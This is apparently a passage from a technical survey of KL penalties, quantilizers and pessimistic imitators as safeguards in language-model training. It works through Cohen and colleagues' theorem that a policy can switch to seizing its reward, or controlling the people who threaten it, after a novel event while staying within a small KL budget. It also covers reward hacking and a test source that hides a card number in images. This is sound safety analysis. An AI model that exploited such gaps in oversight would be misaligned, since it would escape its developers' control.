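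Quantilization has had mixed results in practice. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested it on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, but its true score depended on staying upright and moving ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flawed reward in all three tasks and got lower true scores than the quantilizers. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task, where it copied the best 1 per cent of them. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation, even in a pinball game that was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited set of demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the theorem.

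The guarantee also assumes that hidden benefits are limited. If they are not, the trusted distribution's average may be acceptable only because of rare, very good actions. A quantilizer that discards those actions keeps the hidden harms without the benefits. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

The cap also weakens over repeated choices. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes six choices in a row can make a particular sequence a million times more likely, so the cap has to apply to the whole plan. Training in stages has the same problem. If developers allow a tenfold increase in probability at each of three stages, and measure each stage from the model the last one produced, the total increase can be a thousandfold.

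*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects more generally that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. Running one also takes a lot of compute, because finding an answer in the best millionth of a distribution takes roughly a million samples. The cap at that point is a factor of a million.

### How much reward a given divergence can buy

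A tighter penalty also reduces how much the policy can improve. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain in average reward at the penalised optimum:

E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r] = β · ( KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*) )

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. The formula follows from averaging the earlier expression for the reward over the optimal policy's answers and over the reference model's, then subtracting the second average from the first, which cancels the log Z terms. In the earlier example with three answers and β = 0.25, the two divergences are 3.67 and 3.13 nats. Multiplying their sum by β gives 1.70, which is the rise in average reward from 0.11 to 1.81.

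The square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues could not explain can be consistent with the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who present their formula as disproving it. If the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the exact gain is σ·√(2·KL).

The formula also shows that β limits the total divergence only loosely. Because neither divergence can be negative, the policy's KL divergence is at most the gain in reward divided by β. At β = 0.02, a gain of 1 point allows a KL divergence of up to 50 nats.

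Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared the best policy for a proxy reward with the best policy for the true reward. The difference in true reward between the two policies depends on exp(e/β), where e is the amount by which the proxy overrates an answer. Overrating an answer by 0.1 points multiplies its probability relative to a correctly scored answer by 2.7 at β = 0.1, and by 148 at β = 0.02. They conclude that this difference grows as the penalty shrinks, which is the main mathematical argument for keeping the penalty strong.

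A proxy with small average errors on the reference model's answers can provably do only limited harm. This is close to what defenders of the penalty want, because developers can have people check a sample of those answers. But the bound contains a factor that can reach exp(2/β) for rewards between −1 and 1. This maximum is 7.4 at β = 1 and more than 10^43 at β = 0.02, so the result is informative only when the penalty is strong.

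To see how close real methods come to the limit, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give safe answers and a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The reference for both was a supervised model. They tried many settings for PPO and GRPO, and up to 10,000 samples for best-of-N. The table gives each method's largest gain in reward within 9.14 nats of the reference for the safety task and 7.96 for summarisation.

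| Method | Safety | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.76 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.72 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 0.214 |

Best-of-N came within 2 per cent of the limit on both tasks, while GRPO reached roughly three quarters of it. PPO did about as well as GRPO on safety but reached little more than half of the limit on summarisation, where Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered its two best runs too noisy to feature. A developer who wants a given reward could therefore set a much tighter KL limit with best-of-N, and would also get its cap on rare events, but the model would have to write N answers for every one it gives.

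These gains are scores from the reward models, so they don't measure how good the answers were. A more efficient method gets more proxy reward from each nat of KL divergence, and some of that extra reward may come from errors in the reward models. PPO might even exploit fewer of those errors because it is less efficient.

### What the safeguard needs

This view requires a trustworthy reference model. In Carey's version of the condition, a teacher may leave some failures out of the reward but must not often commit them in the demonstrations. In RLHF, the SFT model has to meet this standard. If it puts a security flaw in 1 per cent of its programs, a 0.1-quantilizer could raise the rate to 10 per cent, and a policy within 1 nat of the SFT model could raise it to 36 per cent.

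A reward model can make large mistakes even about common answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a developer who collects one batch of helpful answers and one of refusals, and has people compare answers only within each batch. The reward model can then rank every compared pair correctly and still overrate refusals as a group by any amount. If the reference model refuses half the time, a policy that always refuses has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from it, so a KL limit would do little to prevent that policy.

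If the errors of several reward models are independent, averaging the models makes the errors cancel out, and the loss from using a proxy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. But averaging does not remove a bias that all the models share, and they may share a preference for length. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, OpenAI's larger reward model preferred the new version 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people.

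The penalty helps only if moving away from the reference model tends to make answers worse. In OpenAI's summarisation work, this relationship disappeared once the policies had improved. In at most half of the comparisons between two summaries from the trained policies, people preferred the one that was more probable under the supervised model. The reward model's ranking still matched people's in 62 per cent of cases.

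## The view that a predictive base model cannot guarantee safety

A model trained on human text only approximates the people who wrote it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this mismatch can make a KL limit ineffective even if those people are completely trustworthy. They prove that if the reference model is an ideal Bayesian predictor of trusted people, a policy can get almost the highest possible reward with a KL divergence from that model that barely grows with the amount of training data. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published the work under the same title at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

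Both versions state that every cutting-edge language model has a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model. That claim is too broad, but the argument also applies when the reference is an SFT model, which predicts the hired labellers.

### What training measures and what safety needs

The argument starts with a trusted demonstrator, a person or group who would never take the bad actions at issue. The imitator is a model trained to predict the demonstrator, and it serves as the reference model for the policy. Safety requires KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) to be small, but nobody can calculate this without knowing the demonstrator's exact probability of taking each action, which is unknown. Developers instead train the imitator until KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) is small, and then limit KL(policy ‖ imitator).

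KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the demonstrator, without the policy being close to the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never deletes a user's files, and the imitator deletes them with probability 0.5 per cent. KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) is then only 0.005 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because it sometimes does something the demonstrator never does. Cohen and colleagues show that the policy's divergence from the demonstrator can be infinite however small the other two divergences are.

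The infinite divergence exaggerates the harm in this example, since the policy deletes files only once in 200 decisions. If the demonstrator's probability of deletion were one in a billion instead of zero, the policy's divergence from the demonstrator would be 0.07 nats. A policy that exploits the imitator's error by always deleting the files is more dangerous. It diverges by 5.3 nats from the imitator, compared with 20.7 nats from the one-in-a-billion demonstrator, so the imitator's error removes about three quarters of the penalty.

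More training does not easily remove errors of this kind. If an imitator starts with a uniform prior over how often the demonstrator deletes files, and then observes 10,000 decisions without a deletion, the estimated probability that the next decision is a deletion is still about one in 10,000. A predictor should give unseen actions some probability, but reinforcement learning can search for those actions and make them common.

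### Solomonoff induction

Cohen and colleagues work out how large these errors must be using Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Like any Bayesian imitator, it averages over many hypotheses about the demonstrator, weighting each by its initial plausibility and by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actions so far. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that make predictions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the starting weight.

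The Kolmogorov complexity of a task, written K, is the length of the shortest program that does it in some fixed programming language. Printing a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can do it. Printing the results of a million coin tosses almost always takes a program of about a million bits, because the results have no pattern that would allow a shorter one. The complexity K(E) of an event E is the length of the shortest program that recognises it.

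No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output. Researchers use it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction. Cohen and colleagues cite AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

### A policy that changes after a new event

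In the theory, an agent acts in one long episode without resets. Trusted people choose its first actions, and the policy chooses the rest. The imitator bases each prediction on the whole history, including the policy's actions. A utility function U gives the history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions. The KL limit applies to the total over all the agent's remaining actions, under the worst-case sequence of observations.

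Theorem 1 states that after any event that has never happened before, some policy with nearly the highest possible expected utility has a limited KL divergence from the imitator.

1. Choose an event E that now happens for the first time. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the agent reaching a point where its next action will probably send an email to the White House.

2. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator, and write a modified version. The modified program runs the original until E happens. After that, it searches for a policy whose expected utility exceeds a target v, and it predicts that policy's actions.

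3. Count the extra bits. The modified program is longer than the original by at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d, where ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far. The search needs the product v·ξ to know when to stop. The constant d is the length of the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The modified program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

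4. Compare the two programs on the data. They make identical predictions until E happens, so no earlier evidence can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays the same, however much data the imitator has seen.

5. Add up the weights. Every program has a modified version, so the modified programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. They all predict the same high-utility policy, π*. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π* gives it.

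The cap on KL follows directly. For every sequence of actions a,

log( π*(a) / ξ(a) ) ≤ Δ · ln 2

where ξ(a) is the imitator's probability for a. KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over the actions of π*, so KL(π* ‖ ξ) is also at most Δ·ln 2 nats. If the modification takes 20 bits, the policy costs at most 13.9 nats.

The theorem in the 2024 text gives the cap as Δ divided by log 2, which is 28.9 nats for 20 bits. This bound is true but about twice as loose as necessary, because the proof's last inequality gives Δ multiplied by log 2. With KL measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms, both forms give 20.

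Most of the KL divergence accumulates at the start. After the policy takes a few actions that fit π* but not the demonstrator, the imitator's weight shifts to the modified programs. The imitator then predicts more of the same behaviour, so continuing it adds little to the divergence.

The cap does not depend on how the demonstrator behaves. Even a demonstrator who would never seek reward at other people's expense leaves no evidence against the modified programs, because those programs' predictions differ from the original programs' only after E.

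Suppose the imitator assigns a switch in behaviour that takes 20 bits to specify the minimum probability the theorem guarantees, about one in a million. Quantilization would keep the switch rare, but a KL limit of 14 nats would allow the policy to make the switch every time.

### Why more data barely helps

More data raises the cap in Theorem 1 mainly by making K(E) larger. As the history grows, more of the simple events have already happened, and the ones that are still new take longer to describe. A developer might expect to relax the KL limit because the imitator has learned more about the demonstrator, but that is not the main reason the cap rises.

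By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur at time t grows more slowly than every computable function of t that tends to infinity. The logarithm of the logarithm of t, for example, eventually overtakes it. The proof uses events of the form "the time is now T", each of which happens exactly once. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, so there is always a future time that can be described simply.

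That moment could be extremely far away, so the proposition alone does not show that an agent would reach it during a real deployment. A cruder calculation is more relevant. A standard code can specify any whole number T in about log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T bits, plus a constant. Specifying a moment around the billionth step therefore takes about 40 bits, which adds 28 nats to the cap. Around the trillionth step, it takes about 50 bits and adds 35 nats, so a thousand times as much experience raises the cap by only 7 or 8 nats.

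The policy also loses nothing by waiting to diverge from the imitator. The KL divergence over a lifetime is the sum of the expected divergences over its parts, so the policy can copy the imitator exactly until something new happens and then use its whole KL budget. Cohen and colleagues compare these new situations to the road conditions that self-driving cars still encounter despite enormous datasets.

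### Total variation distance

Replacing KL with total variation distance could make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of outcomes. Limiting it to 1 per cent would guarantee that a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model has at most about a 1 per cent chance under the policy, which sounds better than many of the guarantees from KL.

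But Theorem 2 shows that the best policy within such a limit makes an action more likely than it is under the reference model only if that action maximises expected reward. With a limit of 1 per cent, the policy can move 1 per cent of its probability to the plan with the highest reward, even if the demonstrator would never carry out that plan. The distance depends only on how much probability moves, regardless of how unlikely the plan was before.

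If the reference model were a perfect copy of the demonstrator, a finite KL limit would rule the plan out completely. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep KL divergence and replace the imitator.

### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) provides the replacement. Its imitator ranks hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator queries the demonstrator for an action.

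The table shows an example with three hypotheses about an office assistant and α = 0.05.

| | Weight | Reply | Wait | Delete files | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| Hypothesis C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Bayesian imitator | – | 0.675 | 0.297 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

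The pessimistic imitator drops hypothesis C because its weight is below the threshold. It gives deletion zero probability because hypothesis A does. A policy that always deletes the files diverges by 3.6 nats from the Bayesian imitator and infinitely from the pessimistic one. If α were 0.005, the pessimistic imitator would also keep hypothesis C. No action would then have positive probability under all three hypotheses, so the imitator would always ask for help.

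Suppose one of the kept hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly. The lowest probability for each action then cannot be higher than the demonstrator's own probability. Dividing the policy's probability by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ demonstrator)

Any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within b nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the pessimistic imitator gives it zero probability, and no finite KL budget allows it. For actions the demonstrator rarely takes, the guarantee is no stronger than any other KL budget's, so it is weak unless the budget is very small.

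This result requires a suitable α. If the true hypothesis about the demonstrator starts with weight w, an α below δ·w ensures with probability at least 1 − δ that the imitator always keeps that hypothesis. For a demonstrator whose program is 1,000 bits long, 99 per cent confidence requires an α below about 10^−303. A program that reproduces a person's decisions would surely be much longer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name the choice of α as a main weakness, along with the assumption that some hypothesis matches the demonstrator exactly.

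They also prove that requests for help become rarer. The expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite, even over an endless life. A probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on a toy problem in which an assistant at a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses, one of them exactly right. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Most steps involved no request from a client, so it needed help with a larger share of its recommendations than 487 in 32,768. With these settings, the theorem's bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 10^50, which is not a useful limit because the sum over 32,768 steps can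 never exceed 32,768.

Cohen and colleagues say that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for a model of useful size, so they could not test this remedy as a reference model.

The system also needs people to be available. In the example above, where the pessimistic imitator asks for help 20 per cent of the time, a policy that always acts must diverge from it by at least 0.22 nats at that step. A hundred such steps would use up at least 22 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to act, and recommend asking a person whenever it declines.

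Finally, the method limits how far the system can outperform people, because it rules out actions that no demonstrator would take, good or bad. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best possible.

### How far the theorem applies to real systems

The theorem describes a predictor that nobody can build, but a similar argument works for any Bayesian predictor. If the predictor gives a total weight of w to hypotheses that predict a high-reward policy after E, that policy's KL divergence from the predictor is at most ln(1/w). The result does not apply to a predictor with no such hypotheses. The theorem does not establish how much weight a real language model gives to a sudden change of this kind, which is the important question.

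Twenty bits is also very short for a program, less than three characters of ordinary text. If the search, the utility function and the description of the event took 1,000 bytes of code, Δ would be 8,000 bits and the cap would be about 5,500 nats, roughly 300 times the divergence of OpenAI's final summarisation policies. The true figure, which nobody has measured, could be much lower, because a program that predicts people probably already contains some planning code that the modified version could reuse.

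Even 5,500 nats could fit within the lifetime KL budget of a long-running agent, since an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10,000 nats over a million tokens. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total instead of the average per token. When a chatbot starts each conversation with an empty history, the policy incurs the KL penalty for the switch again every time, so the theorem is most relevant to agents with long, unbroken histories.

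The theorem also proves only that a high-reward policy with a limited KL penalty exists. Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier theoretical work to argue that such a policy would be harmful. Some of it shows that maximising an incomplete objective can badly damage whatever the objective leaves out. Other papers argue that the best policies for most goals involve gaining power, and that an agent can make its future reward nearly certain only by controlling threats to it, including people.

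Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent could take control of its own reward, and that only unsafe strategies that do this earn nearly the maximum reward permanently. This is plausible for a capable agent that acts in the world for years and can reach the channel that delivers its reward. It is much less plausible for a model that writes one program and gets one point if the program passes its tests. That model may need only a correct program to earn the highest reward, although a flawed test could also reward an incorrect one.

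It is uncertain whether training would find such a policy. If π* fits within the KL budget, an optimiser that gets the most reward the budget allows must achieve at least as much reward as π*. Actual training methods fall short of that maximum, as GRPO and PPO did in experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning also strengthens only behaviour that the policy has tried. The policy would try a one-in-a-million switch about once in a million attempts, and the event that triggers it might never happen during training. An agent that plans by reasoning about consequences would not need to find the switch by accident, so this protection may weaken as agents improve. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the language model Mixtral, the policy learned to say almost nothing. They acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple to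 describe.

Readers who discussed *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong mostly questioned the remedy. One objected that it works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. People can often recognise a good result without knowing how to produce it, so they might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took some steps that no person would have taken.

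Another reader replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. This reply seems too optimistic for problems that people have failed to solve, where there are no examples of success but there might be a test for it. The objection is therefore strong against using the pessimistic imitator for scientific discovery, but weaker for routine work, where people can already show what they want.

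One commenter compared low-KL exploits to adversarial images, which fool an image classifier with changes too small for a person to notice, and suggested applying the penalty at several scales, such as to a summary of the agent's behaviour as well as to its tokens. A policy that does something strange might look normal token by token but odd in summary. The commenter had not tested the idea.

### Work on practical versions

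Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might replace the hypotheses that the pessimistic imitator keeps. They hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. Models trained on similar text could all give too much probability to the same bad action, so that even the lowest of their probabilities would be too high.

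*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a closely related, computable method. It takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, a randomly chosen model writes an answer, and every model computes its probability of writing that answer. The method accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer.

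When s and R are both 1, each answer's probability is the lowest that any model gives it. The pessimistic imitator uses the same formula, with hypotheses in place of models and single actions in place of whole answers.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, where R is the number of rounds. If each of those models has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe answer, the limit for four rounds is four in a million. The guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so risks can build up over repeated use.

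The method works only if the safe models often assign similar probabilities to the same answers. With three models, two of which are safe and overlap by 20 per cent, the chance of getting no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Reducing it below 10 per cent takes 22 rounds, which also multiplies the limit on risk by 22. For long passages of free text, the overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially with length. Kalai and colleagues consider the method better suited to short, tightly specified answers such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

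They tested consensus sampling with an image generator on 30 prompts. One of three sources secretly encoded a made-up credit card number in its images, so choosing a source at random would have returned such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts after one round and on none after four. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works when overlap is high, but it did not test the harder problem of low overlap.

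*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that avoids leaving questions unanswered. If every round fails, the method chooses from the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. This makes the system more useful, but it also means the system answers when the pessimistic imitator would have asked a person.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) keep the requests for help but drop Solomonoff induction. They begin with an agent that faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and without outside information the agent cannot tell which is which. When its situation differs too much from those it already knows, their agent asks a mentor what to do.

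They assume that what the agent learns in one situation is a good guide to similar ones. Under this assumption and standard technical conditions, they prove that the agent's total loss compared with the mentor and its number of requests both grow more slowly than time. But if it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the loss after T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). For n = 10 and a million steps, that is about 530,000, ignoring constants, so the bound is weak unless the situations are simple to describe.

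*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the reasoning behind Theorem 1 to make an agent more cautious. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L. Some of its hypotheses therefore predict that every reward after a new event will be −L. Earlier data cannot rule these out, for the same reason that it cannot rule out a switch to reward-seeking. If these hypotheses have a combined weight of one in a million and L is 2 million, the agent's expected reward after the event is at most −1. When its expected reward falls that low, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor.

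Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for a large enough L, the agent's own reward-maximising policy never causes an event with a short description before a mentor has caused it. Unlike a policy with a KL limit, the agent maximises expected reward almost all the time, and it learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor. But L must double for every extra bit in the event's description, and the bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L.

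The agent also avoids harmless events that are new to it, and it might build a successor without the same restriction. The agent is not computable, and in April 2026 Ebtekar and Cohen still listed computable approximations as future work.

Developers can also build pessimism into a separate safety check instead of the reference model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating, while the system is running, an upper limit on the probability that an action would break a given safety rule. A developer could block any action whose limit is too high. The agent could then do things no demonstrator would do, as long as someone can write down the safety rule.

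*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares PPO policies trained with and without a KL penalty. The penalty made the policy much better when the reward model was ordinary, but worse when the reward model had been fine-tuned to be pessimistic.

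## The view that the penalty can be weakened or dropped

A KL penalty discourages a policy from giving answers that are unlikely under the base model, whether they are good or bad. If the reward is accurate, the penalty lowers performance and prevents little harm. Many developers who train on verifiable rewards have therefore weakened or removed it, mostly for mathematics, programming and agents that use tools, where a program can check the result.

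### Why an accurate check needs less restraint

If a correct solution earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a policy that always solves the problem already has the highest possible score, and further training can't raise that score by making its answers stranger. A learned reward model, by contrast, can keep giving higher scores to answers that people like less. In *Q&A 3*, a set of slides from his course on training language models, Lambert accepts this difference as the main reason developers leave the penalty out. He adds that when his team trained the open model Tülu 3 on verifiable rewards, the model learned mathematics without getting worse at unrelated tasks.

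A policy can reach a correct answer without moving far from the base model. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, the closest policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the base model. For a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts, that is 6.9 nats. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives 0.05 as the KL coefficient in open-instruct, a public training library. With that coefficient, the penalty would be 0.35 points, compared with a reward of 1 point for a correct answer.

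The penalty can be much larger for long reasoning, because training also changes how the model works towards its answer. Suppose a base model has a 1 per cent chance of checking its work at each of 20 points in a solution. A policy that checks at every point diverges from the base model by 92 nats and receives a penalty of 4.6 points, more than four times the reward for a correct answer. The penalty would discourage checking even if checking made the model much more accurate. According to Lambert, DAPO, a public system for training reasoning models, removed the penalty so that the model could explore more freely in long chains of reasoning.

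Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation, because developers no longer have to store a reference model and run it on every answer the policy generates. At one byte per parameter, a frozen copy of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 1.6 terabytes. These savings matter most to small laboratories. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on models of up to that size, describes a training system that uses more than ten additional models. The system keeps their weights in shared storage and loads them when needed, so memory alone is unlikely to force such a developer to give up one reference model.

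In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) provide some experimental support for a weaker penalty. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and found that lower KL coefficients gave better and more stable results. With no penalty, one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, finished training with 66.9 per cent accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems. Its early-stopped checkpoint had scored 66.8 per cent, so continued training did not lower its accuracy.

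They also trained the same model to write text with the highest probability under its original version, with no reward for correct answers. Its accuracy was 63.5 per cent at the early-stopped checkpoint but 19.6 per cent at the end. Short texts tend to have higher total probability than long ones, so the model learned to favour short answers. Training a model to maximise probability under the base model can therefore also cause collapse.

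However, this objective differs from a KL penalty, which also preserves the spread of the reference model's answers. In the runs that varied the coefficient, Mittal and colleagues used as the reference a sharpened version of the original model, in which common answers were even more common, so their results don't directly measure the effect of an ordinary penalty. They also limited training answers to 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, far less than many reasoning models and agents write.

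The case for dropping the penalty is also limited to rewards that a program can verify. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training that used rule-based checks for reasoning and agent tasks, and a language model that judged general answers against written criteria. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a mix of rules and learned judges for general tasks, and warns that some of the learned judges are prone to reward hacking. A developer might reasonably drop the penalty for mathematics and keep it for general tasks.

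### What published recipes do

Many open reasoning models have been published without a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model since Cohen and colleagues claimed in 2024 that every cutting-edge language model had one.

The table shows what several reports disclose. Its 2025 entries, except DeepSeek-V3.2, follow Lambert's survey of published recipes. Open-Reasoner-Zero is an open project that applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and Magistral is a reasoning model from Mistral AI. The last column includes distillation, a later stage that trains a model to imitate other models.

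| Model or method | Year | KL penalty in reinforcement learning | Model from which a KL term measures divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Yes | A reference model |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 2025 | None | None |
| DAPO | 2025 | None | None |
| Magistral | 2025 | None | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Strength varies by domain; a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics | A reference model |
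| GLM-5 | 2026 | None in the reasoning stage | Checkpoints from earlier stages, during distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Coefficient not given | More than ten specialist models, during distillation |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | None | Nine specialist models, during distillation |

Lambert says that the KL penalty toward a reference model is disappearing from recipes for agents. GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fit this description better than DeepSeek's models do. *DeepSeek-V3.2* still includes the penalty in its general training objective. *DeepSeek-V4* used settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek work to train its specialists by reinforcement learning, and it mentions reference models when describing weight compression. DeepSeek therefore probably kept some form of the penalty for the specialists, although the report gives no coefficient.

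Lambert also writes that GLM-5 removes the penalty outright. The *GLM-5* report announces this change in its account of reinforcement learning for mathematics, science, code and problems solved with tools. GLM-5 had separate training stages for agents and for general conversation, so the report supports a narrower claim than Lambert's. It would therefore be wrong to say either that open developers in general use a KL penalty or that they have all abandoned it.

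OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the reference models or KL coefficients used for their current systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the strongest models were trained with a KL penalty. The practices of open developers are weak evidence of how those models were trained.

Even when developers keep the penalty, it may also pull the model towards something other than human text. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in several domains. It then trained a single model on their outputs and put that model through a final stage of reinforcement learning with a KL term. If the reference model was the model at the start of that stage, as is common, it had been trained to predict text written largely by models already trained by reinforcement learning. GLM-5's fine-tuning data also came partly from such models.

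### Distillation towards models trained on rewards

DeepSeek-V4 takes this a step further. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own outputs to match a teacher's token probabilities. The teachers are specialists that DeepSeek had already trained by reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics and coding. The student writes an answer, a teacher computes the probability of every possible next token at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

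L(θ) = Σ_i w_i · KL(π_θ ‖ π_Ei)

where π_θ is the student, π_Ei is the i-th teacher and w_i is that teacher's weight. The trained model comes first in the divergence, as in the RLHF penalty. But this loss has no reward term for the divergence to restrain, so matching the teachers is the whole objective.

The KL term in distillation can therefore encourage behaviour that an RLHF penalty would discourage. Suppose a base model takes an action one time in a million, and reinforcement learning has trained a specialist to take it half the time. A student that always takes the action diverges from the base model by 13.8 nats but from the specialist by only 0.69 nats. A student that never takes it also diverges from the specialist by 0.69 nats. If the action is an exploit that the specialist discovered, distillation pulls the student towards using it half the time.

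Using several teachers could offer some protection. If their weights add up to 1 and they all score the same answer, the best student gives each answer a probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. For example, if one of two equally weighted teachers takes the action half the time and the other takes it one time in a million, the student takes it about 0.1 per cent of the time. However, *DeepSeek-V4* describes the student as learning from the expert relevant to each task, so a cautious general-purpose teacher would have little influence on how the student writes code.

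Moonshot AI used a similar process for Kimi K3. Its report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. The commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that this produced nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, which Moonshot then distilled into a single model. Kimi K3 had no KL penalty in its reinforcement learning, but it still learned to match other models' probabilities.

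*GLM-5* uses on-policy distillation to recover skills that later training had eroded. The teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages, and the prompts come from each teacher's training data. The student receives a score for each token, the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to its own, instead of one score for the whole answer. Some of the skills to be recovered came from supervised fine-tuning, so this stage may partly pull the model back towards predicting example answers.

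The order of the two models in the divergence affects whether distillation works. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) compared the usual student-first order with the reverse on competition mathematics. Training remained stable with the student first, but with the teacher first it became unstable after about 50 steps and accuracy fell towards zero. The teacher-first order pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, even when the student is continuing text that the teacher would not have produced.

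Even stable imitation of a stronger model can lower a student's reward. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proves that ordinary on-policy distillation can raise or lower the average reward. Reward can fall, for example, when a student starts a proof with an expert mathematician's technique but cannot finish it. The paper proposes encouraging the student to copy a teacher's action only if that action improves the student's own expected reward, and discouraging it otherwise. This puts a reward back into the process, so the result depends on the reward's accuracy.

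### Reference models that change during training

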